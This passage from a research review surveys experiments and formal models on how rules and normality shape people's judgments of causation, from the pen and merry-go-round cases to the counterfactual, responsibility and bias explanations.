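Zoe's offence may not explain the whole drop, because the policy also made Alice's login what the company wanted. Other participants rated her login on a scale from blameworthy (-3) to praiseworthy (3). The average was 0.06 without the policy and 1.43 with it, so people seem to have given her credit for complying. A cleaner test would use a policy that forbids Zoe's login and doesn't mention Alice's.

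People can also name a person who broke a rule as the cause, instead of an event that involves no person. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, describe a story in which Mark is rollerblading along a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out, Lauren steps aside in fright, and Mark runs into her. Asked for the cause of the accident, people overwhelmingly choose the cat. If the story adds that rollerblading on the footpath is forbidden, they overwhelmingly choose Mark. But a question about "the" cause allows only one answer, so when more people choose Mark, fewer can choose the cat. Separate ratings of each cause are therefore better evidence of supersession.

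### When either event is enough

All of these cases are conjunctive, meaning that the outcome required both events. When either event would have been enough, people tend to choose the normal one instead. Ozdemir and Walker illustrate this with coffee in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* An office kitchen always has sugar but rarely has cream. Cooper enjoys his coffee only with both, so when he gets both, people tend to say that the cream explains his happiness. His colleague Diane is happy with either, and when she has both, people tend to choose the sugar.

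In 2017, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe predicted this reversal from a formal model and then found it in people's ratings. They called it "abnormal deflation", because people rate an event as less of a cause when it is abnormal than when it is normal. Kominsky and colleagues found supersession in conjunctive cases but not in disjunctive ones, so it also depends on causal structure.

Ozdemir and Walker tested for the reversal with animated boxes that play music when stars on top spin. Participants watched each star four times to learn how reliable it was. One star always spun, one never did, and one spun half the time. A big box played only if two stars spun, while a small box needed only one. In a typical trial, the reliable star and the half-reliable star both spun, the box played, and participants chose which star was the reason it played.

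The big box plays music only if both stars spin (a conjunctive structure), and most adults chose the half-reliable star. The small box plays if either star spins (a disjunctive structure), and most chose the reliable one. In other trials, neither star spun and the box stayed silent. Silence reverses the structures, because one star's failure is enough to silence the big box, while both must fail to silence the small one. Adults' choices followed the structure of the outcome, whichever box produced it.

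The researchers repeated the experiment with stars that spun three times out of four or once out of four, and then with fans that blew balls towards a goal. Across the three experiments, 78, 67 and 71 percent of adults chose the abnormal cause in conjunctive cases, although the 67 percent was not significantly different from chance. In disjunctive cases, 79, 86 and 79 percent chose the normal cause. Since participants had to choose between two causes, we can't tell from these figures whether the abnormal cause lost credit in the disjunctive cases or the normal cause gained it.

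### Order, and outcomes that haven't happened yet

Timing affects causal judgments too. In some versions of the computer story, one woman logs in at nine and the other at half past. With no rule in place, the share of people answering "both" fell from about 80 percent to about 40, and most of that shift went to the woman who logged in later. Reuter and colleagues note that people typically choose the later event when the events are independent, but tend to choose the first when each event causes the next, as in a row of dominoes.

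A broken rule can affect people's causal judgments more than the order of events. When Zoe broke the policy by logging in first and Alice logged in later with permission, 63 percent of participants named Zoe alone as the cause and only 15 percent named Alice alone. Logging in first reduced the blame on Zoe slightly, since 80 percent named her alone when the two logged in at the same time, but this difference was only marginally significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

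The experiment also varied the outcome. When nobody had broken a rule and the two logins deleted emails containing important customer information, the share of people who said that neither woman caused the deletion rose from 11 to 43 percent. There was no such rise when the outcome was good and the logins deleted dangerous spam. Perhaps "Alice caused the emails to be deleted" sounds like an accusation, and people did not want to accuse someone who couldn't have known.

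Norms affect people's causal judgments even before the outcome is known. In the first experiment in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, 275 participants watched videos in which two balls collide and one rolls towards a goal. A paddle either blocks a tube on the way or stays still. The researchers declared beforehand that either the collision or the paddle's behaviour was against the rules. Each video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what "will cause" it to get there. They more often chose whichever broke the rule. The effect was strong in two of the videos and much weaker in the third, where the paddle moved after the collision. In a later experiment that varied which came first, people favoured the more recent event as well as the forbidden one.

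The experiment with the five practice videos also tested whether the norm effect depends on seeing the balls as agents. Half the participants saw balls with smiling faces and were told that people were controlling the balls. These participants were more inclined to say that the collision was intentional, but the norm effect did not differ significantly between the two groups. The estimate was imprecise, so the study doesn't rule out that agency makes some difference.

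### Actions and omissions

People tend to rate an action as more of a cause than an omission with the same result, which may affect their moral judgments. In *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, Cushman and Young (2011) trace the common view that killing is worse than letting die to nonmoral judgments, such as judgments about causation.

Expectations about what is normal partly explain why people usually name actions rather than omissions as causes. At any moment there are countless things a person isn't doing, and nobody expects otherwise, so an action is usually what departs from the normal course of events. But when people expect someone to act, the omission is the departure, as when the gardener fails to water the flowers. Bebb and Beebee think that if the Queen, rather than the gardener, had promised to water them, people would name her omission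 as the cause, even if everyone had behaved the same way on the day.

The videos, which show objects instead of people, support this. When the researchers said that the paddle was supposed to block the tube, more participants chose its failure to move as the cause. Overall, participants chose the paddle's movement more often than its failure to move. They may prefer to choose actions, or they may have chosen the movement because it happened last in those videos. The experiments don't fully separate these explanations.

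Henne, Niemi and colleagues reported in 2019 that people's preference for actions as causes reverses in disjunctive cases, where they rate the omission as more causal. The preference for abnormal events reverses in the same way, as one would expect if people treat actions as abnormal by default.

### Children

Young children also pick out rule-breakers. Samland and colleagues adapted the pen case for five-year-olds. In their version, bears are allowed to take pens and hedgehogs are not. A bear and a hedgehog each take five of the ten pens, leaving none. Both the children and a group of adults tended to say that the hedgehog caused the problem. But Ozdemir and Walker point out that a child could give this answer by matching a bad outcome with a bad animal, without thinking about whether the bear's taking pens mattered too.

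They therefore gave their music boxes, which involve no rules or wrongdoing, to children aged five to seven. In the first experiment, 31 of 32 children chose the normal cause, whatever the structure. In the second, 30 of 32 did. When the music played, the children may simply have credited the star that usually works, and when it didn't, blamed the one that usually fails.

With the fans and balls, the structure made a significant difference, as it did for adults. 94 percent of children chose the normal cause in disjunctive cases, while 43 percent chose the abnormal one in conjunctive cases, so even there they did not prefer it. Ozdemir and Walker suggest that children find it easier to imagine alternatives when they can see how a device works, but they didn't test this directly, and only 32 children took part.

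More than half of the children in the three experiments first answered "both" and chose a single cause only when the experimenter pressed them. "Both" is the right answer in the conjunctive cases by the but-for test.

### How far the findings extend

Participants in these studies ranged in age from five to the mid-seventies but varied much less in language. Sytsma and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, and Reuter and colleagues excluded non-native speakers from their online sample. The ball-and-paddle experiments tested people in the United States, as did Ozdemir and Walker, whose participants all spoke English. The results are therefore good evidence about English speakers, mostly ones who take online surveys, but weak evidence about people in general.

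If the English verb "cause" suggests blame when its subject is a person, speakers of a language with a more neutral verb might show a smaller norm effect in stories like the pen case. The effects with balls and stars should depend less on the verb, so a comparison across languages would be most informative if it included both kinds of case.

Danks and Rose argue that researchers have drawn broad conclusions about causal thinking from one narrow type of data. In their experiments with other types, moral considerations seemed to have no influence. Someone who blames the professor for the missing pens may still be impartial when learning which of two drugs works better.

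For English-speaking adults, the main effects run as follows.

| Structure | Norm status | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | One event breaks a rule or is a malfunction | People favour that event, and the other may lose credit |
| Conjunctive | One physical event is statistically unusual | People favour the unusual event |
| Conjunctive | One person acts out of character | That person gets a lower rating (pen case) |
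| Conjunctive, one event later | Neither breaks a norm | People tend to favour the later event |
| Conjunctive, one event later | Only the earlier event breaks a norm | People favour the earlier event |
| Disjunctive | One event is abnormal | People favour the normal event |

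## Which models predict how strong a cause people see?

The most successful models build on Kahneman and Miller's norm theory. In these models, people imagine several versions of a situation, include normal events more often than abnormal ones, and check how the outcome varies with the candidate cause. A general preference for blaming whatever is unusual or forbidden can't explain why people see the normal event as the stronger cause in disjunctive cases, where either event alone is enough to produce the outcome.

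Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, gave each event a sampling propensity, the chance that someone imagining the situation will include that event. An event has a low propensity if it is rare, forbidden or both. As evidence, they cite studies in which people were asked to imagine how a story could have gone differently and tended to mention possibilities that were common or morally good. But they don't say how to combine rarity and wrongness into one number, so for a story about a broken rule, a researcher has to assume the propensities or estimate them from the ratings.

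The models also take as given which events contributed to the outcome, and predict only how people rank them. They don't explain why people give no credit to a backup cause in a case of preemption, because the backup isn't one of the events being ranked.

### Necessity and sufficiency

In Icard and colleagues' model, someone who wonders whether Billy caused the merry-go-round horse to break imagines the afternoon many times. In some versions, Billy stays off the horse but Suzy still rides, as she actually did, and the person asks whether the horse would have survived. This tests whether Billy's act was necessary. In other versions, where Billy climbs on, the person imagines Suzy either riding or not, whatever she actually did, and asks whether the horse breaks. This tests whether his act was sufficient.

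The strength of the cause is the share of these tests that it passes:

strength = P(absent) × necessity + P(present) × sufficiency

Each P is a sampling propensity. People seem to accept that a cause was necessary just in the actual circumstances, however accidental those were, but they expect it to be sufficient across a range of circumstances. The model therefore treats the background differently in its tests of necessity and sufficiency.

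Let Billy's climbing on have a propensity of 0.1, because the rules forbid it, and Suzy's ride 0.9. The horse needs the weight of both children to break, so each child was necessary. Billy's act is sufficient only in the versions where Suzy is riding, and the reverse holds for her:

Billy: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

Suzy: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

Now suppose the horse is so weak that either child alone would break it. Each child is sufficient, but neither is necessary, because the other would break it anyway. Billy's score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, and Suzy's is 0.90. The order reverses because people mostly imagine Billy staying off, which tests whether he was necessary, and the horse would still break without him.

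Icard and colleagues checked the reversal with 426 participants, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that one character caused an outcome. When the outcome needed both characters, breaking a rule raised the average rating from 3.37 to 5.61. When either character was enough, breaking a rule lowered it from 4.18 to 3.25. The increase was smaller in the one story with a good outcome, in which a car starts. The formula can't explain this because it doesn't include whether the outcome is good or bad.

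### Correlation across imagined situations

Quillien (2020) replaced the two tests with one measure. People see an event as a cause to the extent that it correlates with the outcome across the situations they imagine.

Imagine 100 afternoons in which the propensities are again 0.1 for Billy and 0.9 for Suzy, and the horse breaks only when both children ride it. Billy rides on 10 afternoons, and Suzy joins him on 9 of those. The horse therefore breaks on 9 of the 10 afternoons when Billy rides and never when he doesn't, so the correlation between his riding and the breakage is 0.94. Suzy rides on 90 afternoons, and the horse survives 81 of them, so her correlation is only 0.10.

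For two independent events, where p is the propensity of the candidate cause and q that of the other event, the correlations are:

conjunctive: √[q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)]

disjunctive: √[p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)]

The full model measures how much the outcome would change, on average, if someone intervened on the candidate cause, and then standardises the result. This standardised effect equals the correlation between the cause and the outcome as long as nothing else influences both.

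Sampling by normality alone leaves out what actually happened. Suppose Alice wins a game by drawing a coloured ball from each of two boxes that hold mostly black balls. The likeliest result of a fresh game is two black balls, but it would be odd to treat that as the most natural alternative to her win. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, therefore added a rule that Lucas and Charles Kemp had developed to predict how people answer "what if" questions. For each event, people keep what actually happened with probability s, and otherwise draw again according to how likely the event was:

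propensity = s × (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) + (1 − s) × probability

Quillien and Lucas estimated s at 0.73 from their own experiments. Because Billy climbed on, his propensity rises from 0.1 to 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.76. Suzy's rises from 0.9 to 0.97.

The table compares the models, with and without this pull towards the actual world. In the rows marked "no rule", Billy is allowed to ride and both children have a normality of 0.9. Only the rise and fall of scores within a column matters, because neither model's scores are ratings.

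| Structure | Child | Necessity and sufficiency | Correlation, s = 0 | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive, Billy breaks the rule | Billy | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Conjunctive, Billy breaks the rule | Suzy | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Conjunctive, no rule | Either | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Disjunctive, Billy breaks the rule | Billy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Disjunctive, Billy breaks the rule | Suzy | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
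| Disjunctive, no rule | Either | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Both models predict that breaking the rule raises Billy's score in the conjunctive case and lowers it in the disjunctive case. Both also predict supersession, since Suzy's conjunctive score falls sharply when Billy breaks the rule. Their predictions differ for Suzy in the disjunctive case. In the necessity and sufficiency model, her score depends only on her own propensity, so it stays at 0.90 whatever Billy does. In the correlation model, her score rises when Billy's act becomes abnormal, because the less often he climbs on, the more it depends on Suzy whether the horse breaks.

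### Which prediction fits the ratings?

Icard and colleagues designed their model to leave Suzy's disjunctive score unchanged, because earlier experiments had found no change. In one experiment, a motion detector went off if at least one person was in the room. Participants were as willing to call Suzy the cause when Billy was supposed to stay out as when he was allowed in.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, collected much finer data. In their story, Joe draws from a box with some green balls and a box with some blue ones. He wins a dollar if he gets both colours or, in the disjunctive version, if he gets either. The researchers varied the chance of each draw and asked people how much one of the draws caused him to win. In the disjunctive version, people gave a draw more credit when the other was unlikely, as the correlation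 model predicts. A story with only two conditions could easily miss such an effect, so these data are better evidence for it than those from the motion detector story.

Some results from the conjunctive version didn't fit any model well at the time. Ratings of a draw dropped steeply when it was certain to succeed, and the other draw's probability then stopped mattering. The necessity and sufficiency model implies that the other draw's probability should matter more in this case, because its formula reduces to that draw's propensity. The correlation model predicts the observed pattern, because an event that never varies can't correlate with anything, so a draw that is certain to succeed scores zero. Quillien reported that his correlation model outperformed the other known models on these data.

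The models can also be tested on cases where both people break a norm. Suppose the outcome happens only if both people act, and an action has probability 0.9 if it keeps a norm and 0.1 if it breaks one. In the necessity and sufficiency model, breaking the norm raises a person's causal score by 0.08 if the other person keeps it, but by 0.72 if the other person also breaks it. With plain correlation, the increase is about 0.25 in the first case and 0.20 in the second.

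*An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports two large experiments that tested for this difference. In the first, 1,000 participants rated how far Sam caused a problem, from 1 to 7, across five stories. In one story, Sam and Brook take a library's last two copies of a new book, either by checking them out or by sneaking them into a bag. Breaking the rule raised Sam's rating by 2.30 points if Brook had followed it and by 2.75 if Brook had broken it too. In the second experiment, 3,000 people rated misplaced wires and malfunctioning alien organs, and the increases were 0.98 and 1.55. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting a difference as small as the one in the first experiment takes about 1,500 people, so the second experiment is the stronger evidence.

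When Sam misbehaves, people see Sam as more of a cause and Brook as less of one. If Brook has also misbehaved, the increase for Sam is larger but the decrease for Brook is smaller. These results rule out the simple idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation between the two, because any increase for Sam would then have to equal the decrease for Brook.

The direction of the difference also favours the necessity and sufficiency model, which always predicts it. But Gill and colleagues compared that model with Quillien's original version, which doesn't give more weight to possibilities close to what actually happened. When that weighting is added, with s at 0.73, the correlation formula gives increases of about 0.25 and 0.38, in the same direction as the ratings. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the original version than against Quillien and Lucas's.

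Gill and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the ratings of Joe's draws and found none, even for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, where their model predicts the largest difference. The necessity and sufficiency model's prediction is far off here, and the prediction from correlation with s at 0.73 is off by less. Perhaps only prescriptive norms combine in this way, or perhaps people who see exact numbers treat the task as a mathematical puzzle. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

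### Four games of chance

Quillien and Lucas first fitted both models to nine sets of existing data, including judgments about which states caused Joe Biden to win the 2020 election. Both fit well, but so did a correlation model that didn't favor possibilities close to what actually happened. So they designed four games for which the models would make different predictions.

In the first, a player draws from four urns and needs at least three coloured balls to win. Two urns each have a 10 percent chance of giving a coloured ball, and the other two each have a 90 percent chance. The player draws four coloured balls. No single draw is necessary for the win, so the necessity and sufficiency model predicts more credit for the likely draws. The 37 participants gave more credit to the unlikely ones, by 6.45 to 5.35 on a scale from 1 to 9. Across imagined games, winning usually depends on whether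 an unlikely draw succeeds.

In the second game, the player draws from three urns, with 5, 50 and 95 percent chances of getting a coloured ball, and needs two coloured balls to win. When all three draws succeeded, people gave the most credit to the 50 percent urn. This makes sense if they imagined games in which the unlikely draw failed and the likely one succeeded, so that the result depended on the 50 percent urn. The necessity and sufficiency model predicted the most credit for the 95 percent urn, which people rated lowest.

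Other participants, who saw the 95 percent draw fail and the other two succeed, gave more credit to the 5 percent urn than to the 50 percent urn. The rules and the odds were the same, so the reversal must come from what happened in that game. Correlation without the pull towards the actual world can't explain it. With the pull, people imagine many games in which the 95 percent urn fails again, so both other draws have to succeed and the rarer one matters most. The full correlation model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.99, compared with 0.67 for necessity and sufficiency, but there were only five average ratings to predict.

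In the third game, the player needs an orange ball and a purple one. A draw from the orange urn succeeds 95 percent of the time, a draw from one purple urn 90 percent, and a draw from the other purple urn 5 percent. When all three draws succeeded, people gave the orange ball the most credit, as both models predicted. But the necessity and sufficiency model fitted the average ratings better, at 0.98 against 0.80. It also correctly predicted how ratings would compare between this result and one in which the draw from the 90 percent urn failed.

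The last game resembles pinball. A flipper at the top sends the ball right, and the flipper on that side knocks it into a bucket. The ball never reaches the left flipper, but that flipper's direction still affected how strong a cause people judged the top flipper to be. On average, 357 participants rated the top flipper 7.11 when the left one pointed away from its bucket and 4.95 when it pointed towards it. They were apparently considering what would have happened if the ball had gone left, much as viewers of the billiard clips considered a brick that nothing touched. Ratings also depended slightly on which way the left flipper usually pointed. Only the correlation model predicted this effect, and it also fitted the ratings better overall, at 0.91 against 0.81.

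Overall, the results of these games favour the correlation model, with two reservations. Quillien and Lucas chose the value of s that best fitted the last three games, so the close fit partly reflects this tuning, although they registered their main predictions for those games in advance. They also tested only one version of the rival model. Icard and colleagues had suggested definitions of necessity and sufficiency without committing to them, and a version that gave partial credit to nearly necessary events might do better in the first game.

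The model's success depends on the details of its sampling rule. Quillien and Lucas tried two other ways of favouring situations that are both likely and close to the actual one, and neither reproduced the ratings. But neither research team claims to have shown that people really draw samples, and people might reach similar judgments in some other way.

### Harder cases

The models may be able to explain people's judgments about double prevention, which seemed to favour force theories. In a story from *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025), Mike knocks a bottle over in a bar, and Peter bumps into Jack, who was about to catch it. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually see Mike as the stronger cause. On a sampling model, this is because Peter makes a difference only in the imagined versions of the event where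 Jack would otherwise have caught the bottle. People should therefore see Peter as a stronger cause if Jack is a skilled juggler with the bottle in easy reach than if Jack is slow and far away.

O'Neill and colleagues found this. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated Mike 0.27 higher than Peter when the catch was unlikely, and 0.09 higher when it was easy. In a second experiment with five other stories, people often rated the person who blocked the rescue above the original cause if the rescue would have been routine, though the size of the effect varied a lot between stories. This is hard to explain with a force theory, because Jack never touches the bottle.

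Both models could fit the second experiment, with correlations of 0.96 for the correlation model and 0.84 for the necessity and sufficiency model. But the researchers estimated the propensities separately for each story, which made both models very flexible. In the bar story, the necessity and sufficiency model fitted the ratings only by giving Jack's attempt almost the same propensity when he was skilled (0.96) as when he was slow (0.93).

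The models also score one event at a time, while people often name several events together as the cause. *Plural Causes* (2026) found that judgments about these combined causes depend on how likely each event was, but can't be predicted from the events' individual causal strengths alone. Simple extensions of the sampling models were consistent with the results.

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*. They taught 47 students about four hormones in mice: A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. Each student then made 56 judgments, including how much one hormone's presence was due to another. The predictions from Quillien and Lucas's approach correlated well with the average causal ratings, at about 0.95, but the correlation fell to 0.73 for individual students. When all four hormones were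 present, the approach also underestimated the credit students gave to A, which affects D only through B.

The students differed in how much weight they gave to what had actually happened. The typical value of s was about 0.26, far below 0.73, and about a fifth of the students were best fitted by a model that gave the actual outcome no weight. Rehder and colleagues also tested a new model in which people start from the actual situation and make a limited number of random changes to it. It fitted about as well as Quillien and Lucas's approach. In this model, people stay close to the actual situation because they don't sample for long enough to get far from it. If so, people under time pressure should stay even closer, which researchers could test directly.

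## Is the effect of norms part of the concept of cause or a bias?

A sampling model can predict how people will rate Billy and Suzy without explaining why they rate them that way. Its designers take a low sampling propensity to mean that people don't readily imagine the act, but someone who thinks people single out Billy out of disapproval could take it as a sign of that disapproval. The four main explanations of the norm effect differ on whether people who single out Billy are making a mistake.

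### Four explanations

On the counterfactual view, which Hitchcock and Knobe defended in 2009, the word "cause" describes how one event depends on another. People judge this by imagining alternatives, and a broken rule draws their attention to the alternative in which the person obeys it. They picture Billy staying off the horse, see that the horse would have survived, and call him the cause. This doesn't require disapproval, so norms should also affect people's causal judgments about objects that violate them. And if obeying a rule would have made no difference to the outcome, breaking it should not raise anyone's causal rating.

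The view assumes that people can recognise a violation before they decide what caused the outcome. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) argues that they can in the pen case, because Professor Smith breaks the department's rule whether or not doing so causes a problem. If the rule were "don't cause problems", people would have to answer the causal question first, and the explanation would be circular.

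*How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* (Samland and Waldmann, 2016) examines whether "cause" is ambiguous. "Did Billy cause the horse to break?" can be about what made the horse break or about whether Billy is accountable for it. On this accountability view, norms affect people's answers only when they take the question to be about accountability. Norms should therefore have no effect when the question can only be about the mechanism, or when it concerns things that nobody would hold accountable.

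The philosophers Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose believe that the ordinary concept of cause is partly normative. On their view, "Billy caused the horse to break" means something close to "Billy is responsible for the horse breaking", so people who single out Billy are using the word correctly. Güver and Kneer (2023), in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect*, sum up this responsibility view as saying that the influence of norms is "not a bug but a feature". But the view allows only for influences that properly bear on responsibility, such as what the agent knew or wanted. It would count against the view if an agent's gender or general character affected causal ratings by itself.

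The bias view, which the psychologist Mark Alicke developed, holds that "cause" is purely descriptive and that people misapply it. When someone has behaved badly, people want to blame them, and justify doing so by exaggerating what that person contributed to the outcome. Anything that makes people want to blame someone can therefore distort their causal judgments, even if it is irrelevant to the outcome. Evidence that only relevant misconduct affects these judgments would count against this view, as would evidence of a similar effect for things that people have no wish to blame.

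### The speeding driver

Alicke tested the bias view in 1992 with a story about a driver who speeds home and collides with another car. In one version he is hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Participants saw the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause of the accident, although he was speeding in both versions.

Sytsma repeated the experiment several times and found that people also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* explains that the responsibility view can account for this result, because a bad driver may well be more responsible for a crash. This means we can't use Alicke's story to decide between the two views, but it doesn't show that participants were being fair. They might reasonably have suspected the driver of taking some of the cocaine, or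 they might have thought badly of his driving because they already thought badly of him.

Sytsma has also asked people who "is responsible for" the problem in the pen stories, instead of who "caused" it. People gave higher ratings to habitual pen-takers on both questions. The responsibility view predicted this result, while the counterfactual view suggests that someone acting out of character would get higher ratings.

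Judgments of causation and responsibility might still differ in other cases. *Graded Causation and Defaults* describes a notoriously unreliable neighbour who fails to water the flowers while their owner is away. It tentatively predicts that people will think him just as culpable as a reliable neighbour who did the same, but less of a cause, because the owner should have chosen someone else. If experiments confirmed this, it would be a problem for the responsibility view, but the results for habitual pen-takers give some reason to doubt the prediction.

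### Changing the question

Samland and Waldmann tested the accountability view with a story about two gardeners. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* (Phillips and Kominsky, 2017) repeated the experiment with 610 people and analysed the answers of the 439 who understood the story. The gardeners, Alex and Benni, have always used two fertilisers. Their employer reads that combining fertilisers can damage plants and decides that both men should use only one of them. Alex uses that one, Benni uses the other, and the plants they both look after dry up.

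When Benni ignored the instruction, people were more inclined to pick him out as the cause. But when asked about the chemicals, they were not similarly inclined to pick out the one he applied. His knowledge mattered too. In other versions, he picks up the wrong fertiliser by accident, nobody tells him about the instruction, or Alex lies to him about it. Samland and Waldmann had found that people didn't treat an agent who unknowingly broke a norm as more of a cause than one who followed it. Both results make sense if people take a question about Benni to be asking whether he is accountable, since nobody holds a chemical accountable.

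Researchers can also make the question less ambiguous by changing how participants learn about the causes. When people in an experiment in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* learned the causal facts trial by trial, norms no longer influenced their judgments. This agrees with what Danks and Rose found and with what the accountability view predicts. But seeing many trials may also lead people to judge what generally produces an effect, whereas the counterfactual view is about why people single out one event on one occasion.

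Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, compared "cause" with more specific verbs. They point out that English speakers mostly describe causation with words such as "push", "break" and "put". In their version of the pen case, participants rated whether Professor Smith caused the problem and whether he took a pen. The story didn't say that he took one, so participants had to infer it. In another story, one scientist is supposed to inject a mouse with a dose of poison too small to kill it, and a colleague is supposed to inject an antidote. The colleague secretly injects a second dose of the poison instead, and the mouse dies. The table gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements about a person who either broke the rules or followed them.

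| Statement | Broke the rules | Followed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith caused the problem | 5.32 | 3.70 |
| Professor Smith took a pen | 5.82 | 5.97 |
| Alex caused the mouse to die | 5.83 | 3.58 |
| Alex killed the mouse | 5.80 | 3.65 |
| Alex injected the mouse with the poison | 5.56 | 6.00 |

The rules affected "caused" and "killed" but had no significant effect on "took" and "injected". Schwenkler and Sievers conclude that norms influence only the causal statements people use to assign responsibility for something bad.

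The counterfactual view can also explain these results. Professor Smith would have taken his pen whatever the assistant did, so there is no second contributing event to compare with his action. Schwenkler and Sievers recognised this problem and designed an animation to avoid it. A circle and a square take turns jumping onto a platform, and each jump bounces a triangle into the air. In the end both jump at once, and the triangle flies higher than usual, falls and shatters. When the square jumped out of turn, 39 percent of participants said that it alone caused the triangle to break, compared with 1 percent when both shapes were allowed to jump. When the verb was "bounced", the figures were 15 and 8 percent, which is not a significant difference.

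Schwenkler and Sievers say that the bounce, like the breakage, depended on both shapes. But participants had just watched each shape bounce the triangle on its own, so the bounce was arguably disjunctive, while the breakage was conjunctive. The counterfactual view predicts that breaking a rule raises a rating only in conjunctive cases. The researchers also excluded 156 of their 319 participants for failing a comprehension check, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on "bounced".

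### Broken machines and honest mistakes

Phillips and Kominsky had a different explanation for the gardeners. They suggest that a moral norm makes people imagine a different choice by the gardener, but not different behaviour by the fertiliser. Before asking people about causes, they asked whether it was relevant to consider what Benni could have done differently, or asked the same about the fertiliser. The answers largely matched the pattern of the causal judgments. The distinction between gardener and fertiliser is a fine one, though, because Benni could have obeyed only by applying a different fertiliser.

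If this is right, a norm that applies to an object should have the opposite effect. To test this, Phillips and Kominsky told people about a vending machine that dispenses pencils and erasers. Professor Smith pulls the red lever, an assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil can't get one. In one version, professors may not take pencils. In another, the red lever should produce only an eraser, but it malfunctions and drops a broken pencil as well. The 258 participants in the analysis tended to single out the professor but not the lever when he broke the rule, and the lever but not the professor when it malfunctioned.

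The accountability view can't easily explain the malfunctioning lever, since nobody expects a lever to answer for what it does. In *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019), Kominsky and Phillips argue that all these norms have their effects by changing which alternatives seem relevant. Defenders of the responsibility view reply that people tend to see agency throughout nature, and so apply the same partly normative concept to machines. English speakers do say that faulty brakes were "responsible" for a crash. But this reply makes the view harder to test, because "responsible" no longer has to mean anything moral.

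Another experiment by Phillips and Kominsky removed norm violations by having everyone read the version in which both levers work and both people may take pencils. Some participants then described a way the professor might not have taken a pencil. On average, they rated their agreement that he caused the problem at 33 out of 100, compared with 18 for people who had only summarised the story. Describing how the lever could have behaved differently raised its rating from 9 to 20. Imagining an alternative can therefore raise a causal rating even when there is nothing to blame anyone for. But all these ratings are well below the middle of the scale, so the exercise did not lead most people to call the professor or the lever a cause.

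The counterfactual view, at least in its original form, has more trouble explaining the gardeners who break a norm by mistake. If Benni applies the wrong fertiliser because Alex lied to him, he still breaks a norm, so on that view people should still imagine him doing otherwise. Kominsky and Phillips answered that an act seems abnormal to people only if the agent knows it breaks a norm.

In *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, Kirfel and Phillips tested this idea on a much larger scale. They took 29 norm effects from earlier research on causation, freedom, happiness and other topics, and wrote a new version of each story in which the agent broke the norm unknowingly. Among the 18 effects they could reproduce, the average size was 1.25 when the agent knew and 0.44 when the agent did not. These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of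 answers within a group. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. People also thought it less relevant to consider what an ignorant agent could have done differently.

Kirfel and Phillips think these results are hard for the bias view to explain. If people want to blame a rule-breaker and bend the facts to justify it, they should ignore excuses, yet they pay close attention to what the agent knew. A defender of the bias view can answer that an agent who didn't know about the rule never provokes the wish to blame. Proponents of the responsibility view can say that such an agent really is less responsible. Sytsma has also suggested that moral evaluations determine which alternatives seem relevant. If so, the relevance ratings don't establish that people consider the counterfactual before they make a moral evaluation.

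The study also raises doubts about some of the evidence for the counterfactual view. Kirfel and Phillips reproduced four of the five conjunctive effects on causal judgment, but only one of the four disjunctive effects, in which a rule-breaker should seem less of a cause. They had changed the stories, and they say their samples were probably too small to detect the weaker effects. But the disjunctive effect is the hardest result to explain with an account based on blame, so it matters how reliable the effect is when the causes are people.

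The 2025 experiments on double prevention are better evidence for the counterfactual view. In the bar story, Peter bumped into Jack, who then couldn't catch the falling bottle. People judged Peter to be a stronger cause of the spill when Jack could easily have caught it, although Peter behaved no worse. A defender of the responsibility view could say that it is worse to prevent a sure rescue than a hopeless one. That seems right, but to judge Peter that way, people already have to consider what Jack would have done if Peter hadn't bumped into him.

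Findings about good outcomes favor the blame account over the counterfactual view. Kirfel and Phillips cite work by Alicke, Rose and Bloom and by Schwenkler and Sytsma in which breaking a norm had less effect on causal ratings when the outcome was good. We would expect this if people were assigning blame. The counterfactual view gives no obvious reason to expect it, because the alternatives are the same whether the outcome is good or bad. Reuter and colleagues point out that what Professor Smith did was wrong in two ways, because it broke a rule and had a bad effect. The empty email in their own story did no damage, so a theory based on blame would have to say that people singled out Zoe because they blamed her for breaking the rule.

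### Rules that have nothing to do with the outcome

The views differ most clearly over violations that make no difference to the outcome. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* reports five preregistered experiments on such violations, with 2,688 participants after exclusions. Güver and Kneer distinguish sensible rules that are unrelated to the harm from rules with little or no justification, such as one that lets people skate on a footpath unless they are wearing a grey shirt.

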